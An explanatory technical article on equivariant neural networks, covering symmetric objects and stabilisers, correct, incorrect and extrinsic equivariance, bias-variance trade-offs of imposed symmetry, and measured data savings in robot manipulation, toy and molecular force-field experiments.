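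The method reproduced the transformed pictures well in tests with five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and four rotations, but Dinh and Deny note that it had been trained on all the combinations. It also does not solve the problem of hidden surfaces, and Bouchacourt and colleagues leave rotation in depth for later work.

Another remedy is to give the pose part the same shape as the group, such as a circle for rotations, but training can still go wrong. As the object makes one full turn, its encoding should go round the circle once. If it goes round twice, poses half a turn apart get the same encoding, and more labels will not help the network to distinguish them. The number of times the encoding goes round is its winding number. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* shows that a wrong winding number in a randomly initialised encoder persists under continuous optimisation,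 because a whole number cannot change gradually. Actual training moves in small jumps, which can correct the winding number. For encodings on a sphere, Ravelonanosy, Menkovski and Portegies, in *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement*, compute a similar whole number, the topological degree, to check whether an encoder has the right overall shape.

### Symmetric objects are a different problem

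The triangle's views all lie on one orbit, so its symmetry does not disconnect them. The action is transitive, but it is not free, because three different turns take any view to any other. Transitivity and freeness are independent, so all four combinations occur, as the table shows for plates under all rotations.

| Inputs | Transitive? | Free? | Examples needed to name the plate | Does a view determine the angle? |
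|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square plate with a stripe | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| One plain square plate | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| Two square plates with stripes of different colours | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| A plain square plate and a plain triangular one | No | No | 2 | No |

The network therefore needs more labels when the group action is not transitive. An action that is not free doesn't increase the number of labels, but it causes problems when the network has to output a single angle, as with the robot that could not choose a side to grip, or when a method represents each pose by exactly one element of the group.

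*Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti et al., 2023) solves this by letting the network output a set of transformations. For a plate that looks the same after a half turn, the output might be {20°, 200°}. If the plate is turned by 30°, the output should become {50°, 230°}. The method, EquIN, trains on pairs of pictures with a known transformation g between them. It applies g to the set for the first picture and penalises the distance from each resulting element to the nearest element of the set for the second.

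The network has no labels for which objects are symmetric, but equivariance requires its output set to have every symmetry of the input. If a half turn leaves the picture unchanged and the set contains 20°, it must also contain 200°. A set with extra elements could also meet this requirement, so a second penalty pulls the elements together. If this penalty is too weak, the extra elements remain, and if it is too strong, all the elements collapse into one. A separate network learns to identify the orbit.

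In the tests, the network had to transform the encoding of one picture so that, out of 20 pictures, the correct one was closest to the result. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The first row of results covers pictures of one to five arrows arranged in a circle. The second covers five household objects, vehicles and furniture models turning about an axis, and the third covers a tetrahedron, a cube and an icosahedron turning freely in space. Pérez Rey and colleagues also tested the rotating grid of Dupont and colleagues.

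| Pictures | One transformation per picture | EquIN, best set size tested | Rotating grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 36.8% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Object models | 53.8% | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Solids | 12.3% | 79.5% | 77.2% |

The rotating grid does well because a symmetric object can have a symmetric grid, much as it can have repeating blocks under a distributed operator. EquIN needs a set at least as large as the object's stabiliser, which is the group of rotations that leave the object unchanged. The icosahedron has 60 such rotations. On the solids, EquIN scored 13.9% with sets of 24 elements, 59.6% with 60 and 79.5% with 80. EquIN does not cover cones, cylinders or spheres, which have infinitely many such rotations.

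A lack of freeness can also limit how far a learned rule extends. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that follows an object through a series of transformations and writes down the object's state after each one, which is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning. The paper compares actions that are both transitive and free with the action of all permutations of n items on those items. For example, exactly one turn of a six-hour clock takes 2 to 5, whereas 24 of the 120 permutations of five items take item 2 to place 5.

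Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can learn both tasks. After training on short series, it can follow far longer ones if the action is transitive and free. For the permutations, it can follow series longer than those in training only by a constant factor. They trace the difference to attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier text to use. In the permutation task, the network still gives some attention to irrelevant steps, which weakens its focus on the right one as the series grows. Experiments with a clock of six positions and permutations of five items agreed with the theory, although these two groups also differ in size and in whether the order of composition matters.

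The transformer can overcome this limit by solving series twice as long as those it has trained on, training on its own solutions, and repeating the process. Huang and colleagues prove that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in their setting. The theorem is about the length of the series, not the number of labelled examples per orbit, but it shows that a network can learn a transitive action that is not free and still fail to extend it as far as a free one.

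### A test with two inputs

We can test whether one example could be enough for a class by checking whether the learned transformations map one of its members to another. The two members should differ as much as the labelled example will differ from future inputs. If the network will have to classify new chairs, two views of the same chair are too similar for this test.

1. Encode both inputs, x and y.
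2. Apply the learned transformations to the encoding of x, including repeated steps and combinations, and keep the result closest to the encoding of y.
3. Do the same with inputs from other classes in place of y. If x gets just as close to those, the transformations are too flexible, and a close match means little.
4. Repeat the search from y to x, in case the transformation works in only one direction.

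How a search fails suggests the cause. If different views of one chair match but different chairs do not, each chair has its own orbit. If a match holds over two steps but fails over ten, that suggests errors in composing the transformations. If the views match until a new surface appears, the first picture probably lacked information about that surface. If several transformations match equally well, the object is symmetric, and one label can still cover all its views.

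Repeating the test on many pairs gives a rough count of the labels needed. Suppose 60 photographs of chairs fall into 25 groups, with matches inside each group and none between them. Labelling one photograph from each group takes 25 labels instead of 60. The next photograph of a chair may still start a 26th group, and this is likely if many of the 25 groups contain only one photograph.

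## What happens when the network's symmetry is not the task's?

Rotating a 6 by a half turn gives a 9, so the two digits can lie on the same orbit. A network that is invariant to half turns must give them the same label, so learning from a single labelled 6 makes it label 9s as 6s. Here the group connects real inputs that have different labels, but in other tasks it connects real inputs only to images that never occur.

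### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses half turns of digits to distinguish three cases. An upside-down 0 is still a 0, so invariance to half turns is correct for 0s. An upside-down 6 is a 9, so the invariance is incorrect for 6s. An upside-down 4 is not a digit and does not appear in the data, so the invariance is extrinsic for 4s.

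To state this exactly, let t(x) be the correct output for an input x that occurs in the data, and let g be a transformation in the network's group. The network's equivariance at x under g is

- correct if gx also occurs and t(gx) = ρ(g)t(x);
- incorrect if gx also occurs and t(gx) ≠ ρ(g)t(x);
- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

The definitions apply to each pair of an input and a transformation, so one network can have all three kinds of equivariance on one task. An equivariant network extends a single label to transformed versions of the input, where the label is right if the equivariance is correct and wrong if it is incorrect. If the equivariance is extrinsic, the network will never have to classify those transformed inputs, so the single-example theorem does not reduce the number of labels needed.

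### The error that more data cannot remove

An invariant classifier gives every input on an orbit the same label. If it chooses the label y, it is wrong on every input there whose correct label is not y, so its best choice is the label with the most probability on that orbit. Let P(O) be the probability that an input falls on the orbit O, and P(O, y) the probability that it falls on O and has the label y. The orbit then adds at least

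P(O) − max P(O, y)

to the error, where the maximum is over all labels y. Adding this up over all orbits gives a lower bound on the classifier's error. A classifier that chooses the majority label on every orbit attains the bound, so it cannot be improved.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four inputs and a transformation that swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, while x₂ and x₃ share the remaining 0.3 and have the same label. An invariant classifier must give both inputs in an orbit the same label, so on the first orbit it does best to choose the label of x₁ and misclassify x₀. It can classify x₂ and x₃ correctly, so the lower bound on its error is 0.3 and its accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

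A learner with one label per orbit will usually do worse than the bound, because it does not know which label is the majority one. If it sees one random example from the orbit of x₀ and x₁, that example is x₀ with probability 3/7, and its error is then 0.4. Its expected error is about 0.34.

An earlier experiment reached a similar limit almost exactly. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, showed networks two pictures of three coloured ducks and asked by which multiple of 45° the ducks had turned. In one version, the label changed sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning both pictures together can change which duck is on the left, so a network that is invariant to such turns cannot know the sign. The sign makes no difference for turns of 0° and 180°. For the other six turns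 the network can be right only half the time, so its accuracy is at most

2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%.

The trained network's accuracy matched this limit, and an ordinary convolutional network did better.

The bound is harder to apply to real digits. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. On printed digits, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the data, so a network that can't tell them apart should be at most 90% accurate. The network reached 92.5% because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6. An ordinary network reached 96.6%. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, since a mirrored 2 can look like a 5. Anyone using the bound therefore has to know which inputs coincide after a transformation, and how common they are.

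An invariant network gives the same output for every input in an orbit. For numerical outputs, its mean squared error on the orbit is smallest when that output is the average of the correct answers, and this minimum error equals their variance. The same argument applies to an equivariant network after transforming each correct output back to a common pose, provided that the transformations preserve lengths.

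Suppose the robot sees the striped plate equally often at four angles, but at one of them a wall blocks the striped edge and it has to grip the opposite one. Turned back to the reference view, the correct arrows are (1, 0) three times and (−1, 0) once. Their average is (0.5, 0) and their variance is 0.75. The best equivariant network points to the striped edge at all four angles, with an arrow half the correct length, however much it trains.

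*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) finds that a mismatch between the network's symmetry and the task's also worsens calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The network's confidence may therefore not reliably show when its predictions are wrong.

### Transformed inputs that never occur

Extrinsic equivariance sets no lower limit on the error. If each orbit contains only one real input, a sufficiently flexible invariant network can give every real input its correct label. The constraint can still make the task easier or harder to learn.

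The network's symmetry made learning easier in most of the duck experiments, even though the task didn't share it. Wang, Park and colleagues altered the pictures in several ways so that a rotated picture no longer looked like anything in the data. The equivariant network still beat an ordinary network of similar size, especially with little data. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies did nearly as well as the equivariant one, even though no test picture looked like those copies.

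They found the same in five simulated robot tasks with a tilted camera, where rotating the image is not the same as rotating the scene. The equivariant robot learned better than all the alternatives they tried. Its performance fell as they lowered the camera from directly overhead, most sharply between 30° and 15° above the horizontal. Equivariance probably helps because a rotated image still shares many features, such as edges and corners, with an image of the rotated scene. This similarity shrinks as the view becomes more oblique.

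When the camera pictures were mirrored at random without changing the correct action, the robot's equivariant network could barely learn, while an ordinary network still learned a useful policy. The extrinsic equivariance had become incorrect because mirrored pictures now occurred in the data.

Extrinsic equivariance does harm when it stops a model from using the most informative feature. Suppose the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have one label, and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have another. A linear classifier can separate them by the sign of the third coordinate. Invariance to flipping that sign is extrinsic, because none of the flipped points is in the data, but it forces a linear classifier to ignore the third coordinate. The remaining two coordinates place the points at the corners of a square whose opposite corners share a label, so no straight line classifies more than three of them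 correctly.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the same effect in a robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the table were different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network equivariant to mirroring could tell left from right only by learning which of ten shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, and an ordinary network in 99.5%. There is no general theory yet of when extrinsic equivariance helps, but in these harmful cases the answer depended directly on something that the transformation changes.

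### When a partly wrong symmetry still pays

An incorrect symmetry can help when labels are scarce. Suppose an object appears in twelve equally likely poses, and the label is A in ten of them and B in two. A learner that copies one random label to every pose is right with probability (10/12)² + (2/12)², or about 72%. A learner that treats the poses as unrelated has one correct label and guesses the other eleven, which gives about 54%. With more labels, the copying learner can use the majority label, but it never exceeds 83%. The second learner matches that with labels for eight different poses and reaches 100% with all twelve.

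This is a trade between bias and variance. A constraint adds bias if the correct function does not satisfy it, but it also leaves fewer quantities to estimate from noisy data. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, analyse the trade for a wide class of models. They write λ for the share of a group's transformations that the model respects. For a finite group and enough data, the part of their error bound that depends on λ is

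C²λ^(2/d) + C₁/√(nλ),

where n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the group, and C and C₁ are constants. More symmetry raises the left-hand term, which comes from bias, and lowers the right-hand one. The sum has a single minimum. For d = 1, which roughly describes turns around a circle, the minimum is at a λ proportional to n^(−1/5), so a hundred times as much data divides the best share by about 2.5.

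The formula is of limited use for choosing a network's symmetry. Its left-hand term depends on how smoothly the correct answers vary, whether or not they follow the group, so minimising the bound does not identify the task's symmetries.

Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, get a more exact answer for linear networks. Their inputs and outputs are lists of d numbers arranged in a ring. The correct map is equivariant to shifts around the ring, except for a part of size ε, measured relative to the equivariant part. An unconstrained layer has d² weights to estimate, while a convolution has d. With noise of variance σ² in each output, the errors are approximately

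- σ²d²/n for the unconstrained layer;
- ε² + σ²d/n for the convolution.

The convolution is better until the number of examples reaches

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the predicted number of examples is 3,300, and the measured number was 3,357. When the departure from symmetry was four times as large, the prediction fell to 206 and the measured number to 224. A nonlinear two-layer network showed a similar change. With ε = 0.4, its equivariant version was still better at 800 examples but worse at 3,200.

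If the task partly breaks the ring's symmetry in no particular pattern, the best network on average is equivariant to either all the shifts or none. A network equivariant to k of the d shifts has d²/k weights. Its expected bias is ε²(1 − 1/k)d/(d − 1), and its variance is σ²d²/(nk). Both are linear in 1/k, so their sum is lowest at one end of the range of k. Mohammad and colleagues tested 60 combinations of ε and n, and an intermediate group was never the best.

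Requiring symmetry under an intermediate group is useful when the correct map nearly has that smaller symmetry. In another test, requiring all twelve shifts added a bias of 0.129, and requiring only the four shifts by multiples of three places added 0.0064. Setting the errors equal gives a changeover from twelve shifts to four at about 49 examples, and from four to none at about 4,200. In the measurements, twelve shifts were best up to about 50 examples, four were best from 80 to 2,500, and none was best from 5,000 on.

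Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, found this pattern in real data. They trained networks on 100 pictures to fill in masked areas, and required equivariance to swapping any pixels within the same patch, which is not an exact symmetry of pictures. As they shrank the patches from the whole picture to single pixels, the error first fell and then rose, so a wrong symmetry with patches of intermediate size worked better than none. The gain can be small. In forecasts of Los Angeles traffic, treating road sensors as interchangeable within two clusters gave an error of 3.150, compared with 3.173 when all were interchangeable and 3.204 with nine clusters.

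A designer can also soften the constraint by adding an unconstrained network to an equivariant one and penalising the size of the unconstrained network's contribution. Wang tried this with the networks that predicted how rotated scenes would change. The combined network could fit a broken symmetry, but it lost some accuracy in unfamiliar orientations and was no longer exactly equivariant. The unconstrained part has to learn from examples in each pose, so one label no longer determines the labels for the rest of the orbit.

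### Data that favour some poses

Even if the labels follow the symmetry exactly, the data may favour some poses, as photographs of faces do. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* calls this distributional symmetry breaking and proposes a test for it:

1. Divide the data set randomly into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each input in one half.
3. Train a small classifier to tell which half an input came from.
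4. Measure its accuracy on inputs held out of training.

If all poses are equally likely, the two halves look alike and the accuracy is about 50%. If every object appears in only one pose and the group consists of the four quarter turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the randomly turned inputs, or an eighth of all inputs, end up in their original pose, where the classifier cannot recognise them as turned. If the group instead contains all rotations in space, the accuracy can approach 100%.

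Common data sets were far from symmetric. The classifier was 86.9% accurate for quarter turns of MNIST digits. For rotations in space, it was 93.9% accurate on ModelNet40, a set of computer models of objects in 40 categories, and 98.3% accurate on QM9, a set of small molecules. The software that generated the molecules may have aligned them by default.

With such alignment, augmentation can reduce accuracy. On ModelNet40, a network trained without rotated copies correctly classified 78.1% of test objects in their usual orientations. Training on rotated copies lowered this to 62.0%, and an equivariant network reached 60.1%. But when the researchers rotated the test objects, the accuracy of the network trained without rotated copies fell to 16.9%. It had learned to use orientation as a clue, which helps only when new objects have the usual orientations.

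The molecules were just as aligned, yet augmentation did not hurt. In a related set, QM7b, it roughly halved the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, an arrow describing how its electric charge is spread, even for molecules in their original orientations. One difference is whether orientation predicts the label. A classifier that saw only an estimate of each ModelNet40 object's orientation named the object correctly 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Orientation was almost useless for predicting the QM9 properties the researchers tested. When they turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment lay along one axis, orientation became very informative, and a network without augmentation beat an equivariant one.

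The parts of a molecule are also less aligned than the whole. The same test could identify rotated fragments of QM9 molecules only 65.9% of the time. A network that processes small neighbourhoods can therefore apply what it learns about a fragment in one orientation to the same fragment in another. This may explain why equivariance helps on aligned molecules, but the researchers did not establish it as the cause.

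Orbit averaging of a trained model can also fail. Elesedy and Zaidi's proof that averaging always lowers the squared error requires all poses to be equally likely. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are nearly equal in the data, the correct output is a, and the symmetry reverses the sign of b. A learner may fit 5a − 4b, which is accurate on this data. Averaging it over the symmetry removes b and leaves 5a, which is five times too large.

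Augmentation avoids this problem when a linear model has more examples than inputs. It makes *b* useless during training, so the learner has to fit *a* properly. For normally distributed data, the error then falls as it did for the thermometers, even if the data favour some poses, because there are fewer weights to fit. Augmentation can do harm when there are more inputs than examples, which is closer to the case of a large neural network. It prevents the learner from using an input such as *b*, which may carry the same information as an invariant one.

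### When a small network should break a true symmetry

The best network may not be symmetric, even with a correct symmetry, perfectly symmetric data and unlimited training. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) shows this for networks that compare two inputs through a limited number of products.

The cosine of the angle between two directions x and y in space is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. It stays the same when both directions rotate together, and computing it takes three products. A network limited to two products can compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which is right for horizontal directions but gives 0 instead of 1 when comparing the vertical direction with itself. A rotation-invariant network with two products can only output a constant, which is worse on average than x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

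In general, the symmetry groups the patterns that such a network can use into blocks. For directions in space, the blocks contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A symmetric network must use a block whole or leave it out, because rotations mix the patterns within it. Let U be the signal in the strongest k patterns, and let I be the most signal available from whole blocks with at most k patterns in total. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², staying symmetric raises the best achievable log loss by exactly

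(U − I)/(2σ²).

In one example, each pattern contributes 1 in the first block, 0.64 in the second and 0.36 in the third. An unrestricted network with room for six patterns can use the first two blocks and two patterns from the third, for a total of 1 + 3(0.64) + 2(0.36) = 3.64. A symmetric network can use only the first two blocks, for a total of 2.92, and two places stay empty. The penalty for symmetry is 0.72/(2σ²). With room for four or nine patterns, whole blocks fit exactly and the penalty is zero.

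Chlon and Chlon checked this on attention heads, which score how relevant one piece of a transformer's input is to another. Among sizes up to 20, heads trained by squared error to reproduce a symmetric score were symmetric only at sizes 1, 4, 9 and 16. The rule was less reliable for ordinary attention that focused sharply on a few items, where non-symmetric heads beat every whole-block head at 16 of the 20 sizes. At size 10, however, training failed to find a symmetric head that would have been better, so a broken symmetry does not prove that the network was too small.

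For directions in space, a head of size 64 can fit the first eight blocks, so the extra error is probably small. It can be larger for inputs with more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, the first four blocks contain 1, 16, 135 and 800 patterns, and a head of size 64 cannot fit the third. More capacity removes the extra error, but more data does not. Without enough capacity, the network with the lowest average error is more accurate on some poses than on others, and being right about one pose does not guarantee being right about the rest.

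### Learned groups that are too large or too small

A learned group that is too large merges classes. Dinh and Deny left the 9s out of their digit experiments for this reason. Five of their 36° steps make a half turn, so a search over all ten poses could have matched a 9 to a stored 6. The mistake may not be detectable from unlabelled data. If a data set contains equally many 6s and 9s, a half turn can leave the distribution of pictures unchanged, so a method like LieGAN would accept the half turn as a symmetry.

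As with the stretched chairs, harmless steps can combine into a harmful transformation. For example, six 30° tilts turn a 6 into a 9. If a learner limits the number of steps to avoid this, the allowed transformations no longer form a group, but this does not invalidate Petrache and Trivedi's bounds, which do not require a group.

When the learned group is too small, the labels stay correct, but the network needs more labelled examples than it would with the full group, as with the network that had learned only a 40° turn. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), the labels were invariant to a set of rotations and reflections, but the network used only the rotations, so the measured reduction in labelled examples is smaller than the full group would give. Leaving out the reflections halves the group, so a typical orbit may need two labels instead of one.

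More labels make up for a group that is too small, but they cannot remove the error caused by one that is too large. To check whether the group is too large, a learner can collect pairs of labelled inputs that the learned transformations connect and measure how often their labels disagree. If the pairs are drawn at random from the same orbits as future inputs, this rate estimates the error from copying one random label along each orbit. The rate would be about 28% in the example with twelve poses. If most of the disagreements involve one transformation, such as the half turn, the learner can exclude it and any steps that combine to produce it.

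## How large is the saving in practice, and does it last?

In theory, a network that is equivariant to a known group of |G| transformations needs up to |G| times fewer examples than an ordinary network. Measured savings are less consistent. On one robot task, an equivariant network did better with one demonstration than an ordinary network did with a thousand. In another experiment, an equivariant network did worse than an ordinary one on inputs similar to its training data.

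### Robot demonstrations

Huang and colleagues tested their Equivariant Transporter on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up objects and puts them down. They trained it to imitate 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, then tested it on 100 new arrangements of the objects. They compared it with the original Transporter Net, which lacks the added equivariance to the angle at which the robot puts the object down. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit on tasks that take several moves. Each cell of the table gives the new version's score, followed by the original's.

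| Task | 1 demonstration | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a block | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Packing boxes | 98.3 / 56.8 | 99.4 / 58.3 | 99.6 / 72.1 | 100 / 81.3 |
| Assembling kits | 63.8 / 28.4 | 90.6 / 78.6 | 98.6 / 90.4 | 100 / 94.6 |
| Aligning a box with a corner | 41.0 / 35.0 | 99.0 / 85.0 | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 98.0 |
| Stacking a pyramid | 34.6 / 13.3 | 80.0 / 42.6 | 90.8 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 78.2 |
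| Arranging a rope | 31.0 / 21.9 | 85.0 / 73.2 | 92.3 / 85.4 | 98.4 / 92.1 |

On the box-packing task, the new version scored higher with one demonstration than the original did with 1,000. With ten demonstrations, it scored slightly higher on the pyramid than the original did with 1,000, and about the same on the kits as the original did with 100. On block insertion, the original left no room for improvement. A plain convolutional network that outputs the two positions directly scored 0 on that task with one demonstration and 8 with 1,000, but it differs from Transporter Net in more than its symmetry.

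The new placing layers are equivariant to six rotations, in steps of 60°, so each demonstration should count as at most six, which is too few to account for the largest of these savings. Easier training may explain part of the rest, since the new version reached high scores in far fewer training steps on the two tasks for which Huang and colleagues plotted its progress.

A demonstration also contains more than one labelled example, since each demonstration of the pyramid, for instance, shows the robot where to put six blocks. The scores are probably a little high for both systems, because Huang and colleagues report the best result each one reached during training.

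A real robot arm learned three tasks by being pushed through ten demonstrations of each. In 20 trials per task, it inserted the block and put the box in the bowl every time, and built the pyramid 17 times. Ten demonstrations can therefore be enough outside a simulator, but these results do not measure a saving, because no other system attempted the same tasks on the real arm.

### New poses and new objects

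All ten simulated tasks tested the robot on new poses. Three of them (packing boxes, assembling kits and aligning a box) also used objects that had not appeared in the demonstrations. The next table gives the average scores for these three tasks and for the other seven.

| Tasks | System | 1 demonstration | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New poses only | New version | 75.1 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
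| New poses only | Original | 58.3 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 94.6 |
| New poses and new objects | New version | 67.7 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 100 |
| New poses and new objects | Original | 40.1 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 91.3 |

The new version still had an advantage on new objects, which in two of the three tasks were just other boxes. But boxes of different proportions lie on different orbits, so the robot has to rely on the new object looking similar to the ones in the demonstrations.

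The scores for aligning a box show the difference between the two kinds of generalisation. The new version scored only 41.0 with one demonstration and 99.0 with ten. If the box had been the same every time, its rotations would have formed a single orbit, and one demonstration could have covered them. The improvement may come from seeing ten boxes instead of one, but the experiment did not vary the number of boxes separately from the number of demonstrations.

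### An experiment with a known group

In robot tasks, the saving is hard to compare with the size of the group because the systems differ in many other ways. Ahmed Adly's *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* uses a task simple enough for this comparison. The inputs are points in a flat ring. The label depends only on the angle, with n petals labelled 1 alternating with n gaps labelled 0. Turning the ring by any multiple of 360°/n leaves the labels unchanged, so these turns form a group of n elements. Adly varied n from 1 to 12 and flipped 5% of the labels at random.

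Every version used the same small network, with 1,185 weights. The unconstrained version ran it once on each point, while the equivariant version ran it on the point's n rotated copies and averaged the outputs. Adly tested training set sizes that doubled from 50 to 6,400, looking for the smallest at which at least three of five networks, started from different random weights, reached 80% accuracy.

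| Petals | Right group | No constraint | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | More than 6,400 |

With 12 petals, the equivariant network needed 400 examples and the unconstrained network needed 6,400, a factor of 16. The theoretical prediction is 12, but the measured factor could only be a power of two. The saving in computing was much smaller because the equivariant network runs 12 times on each example, so one pass through its data takes 4,800 runs, compared with 6,400 for the unconstrained network.

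More petals make the task harder for every network, so Adly looked at how the ratio between the two networks' requirements grows with n. If the saving equals the size of the group, doubling n should double the ratio, which gives a slope of 1 on a graph of log₂(ratio) against log₂(n). The measured slope was 1.28, so each doubling of the group multiplied the saving by about 2.4. The 95% confidence interval was 0.92 to 2.05, but it does not account for random differences between the five networks.

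A smaller rerun with new random starting weights gave a much weaker result. Allowing for differences between networks, the average slope was 0.54, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. With 12 petals, the equivariant network needed 1,600 examples and the unconstrained one 3,200, so the saving shrank from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2. The slope in the rerun also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%.

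A third run used more closely spaced training-set sizes and gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. It is inconclusive because it covered only three group sizes and stopped at 1,600 examples. Adly chose this way of measuring the saving after seeing the first results, and calls the study exploratory. The experiment supports the claim that the right symmetry reduces the number of examples needed, but does not establish that the reduction equals |G|.

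### Averaging over the wrong turns

The wrong-group network in the table also averaged over n copies, but it rotated them in steps of 0.7 times the correct angle. With three or more petals, it needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained network at every size where both reached the target. So requiring some symmetry is not enough to save data. A general penalty on large weights did not help either.

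A short calculation suggests that the wrong turns do so much damage because averaging over them cancels most of the pattern the network has to learn. With four petals the pattern repeats every 90°, and the wrong step is 63°, or 70% of a repeat. The four copies are therefore shifted by 0%, 70%, 140% and 210% of a repeat, which is equivalent to 0%, 70%, 40% and 10%. Averaging a wave over these shifts leaves only 18% of its height, and between 10% and 18% remains in every other case with three or more petals. The network can compensate by producing larger outputs, but most of the pattern is still cancelled. With two petals, 59% of the wave's height remains, and the network needed no extra examples.

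The statistical evidence for harm is less direct than the table. When Adly compared the slopes for the wrong and right groups, the confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero. When Adly compared the wrong group with no constraint, the slope was −0.77 and the interval ran from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero.

### Familiar and unfamiliar orientations

Adly drew the training and test points from the same full range of angles. Robots, however, often train on data that cover only some orientations and later encounter others. Wang tested the networks that predict how a 3D scene will change after an action, using orientations both inside and outside the training range. The training scenes covered only a quarter turn about one axis. As before, predicting no change scores 1, and lower is better.

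| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Ordinary, familiar orientations | Ordinary, other orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.85 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 2.02 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

In familiar orientations, the ordinary network was better at every size. It had about seven times as many weights, and the equivariant network's design limited what it could compute. In another of Wang's tests, objects exerted turning forces on each other, which the basic equivariant layers cannot represent exactly. In familiar orientations, the ordinary network's error on this test was 0.07 and the equivariant network's was 0.30. In new orientations, the ordinary network's error was about 12 times as large as in familiar ones, while the equivariant network's error stayed the same.

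The two columns for the ordinary network measure different things. The error in familiar orientations shows how well the network interpolates between nearby examples. Equivariance can help with this by pooling examples from different poses, but there is little to pool if the poses are already similar, and a flexible network may interpolate well without it. The error in new orientations depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, because its training data don't determine the answers there. With an equivariant network, examples in one pose do determine the answers in another.

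A single number for the saving can therefore mislead. To reach a score of 0.6 in familiar orientations, the equivariant network needed more examples than the ordinary one. In new orientations, the table gives no finite saving because the ordinary network never even reached 1.

Wang gave each network the same number of training steps, which may have held back the larger one. A further experiment instead fixed the number of passes through the data, so larger data sets brought more training. The ordinary network's error in new orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples but rose to 0.96 with 8,192, about four times the equivariant network's error. The extra training on the old orientations had made its predictions for new ones worse.

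Recordings from a real robot arm gave a similar result. Wang used 1,240 steps from 40 recordings, in which the arm mostly pointed down. In the natural orientations, the equivariant network's error was 0.003 and the ordinary network's was 0.004. After a computer rotated the recorded motions at random, the ordinary network's error was 11 times as large. The arm never performed these rotated motions, so the test checks the networks' predictions, not the robot's behaviour in new positions.

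### Does the advantage survive at larger scale?

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) used a problem about interacting rigid bodies to test a common argument against equivariant networks, that a large enough ordinary network will learn the symmetry from data. According to Wang's summary, equivariant networks needed less data, but ordinary networks trained on transformed copies caught up if they made enough passes through the data. The extra passes use more computation, and the equivariant networks were still better at every computing budget tested.

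Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion in favour of equivariance. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. The training set contained 34 million molecular structures, and in the main experiments each network saw every structure at most once. They fitted the error to the formula

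L = AN^(−α) + BD^(−β),

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and A and B are constants. They also fitted the lowest error reachable with an amount of computation C as a constant times C^(−γ). A larger exponent means that the error falls faster.

| Network | Data (β) | Weights (α) | Computation (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| EGNN, which uses arrows in space | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
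| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN, which uses finer patterns of direction | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

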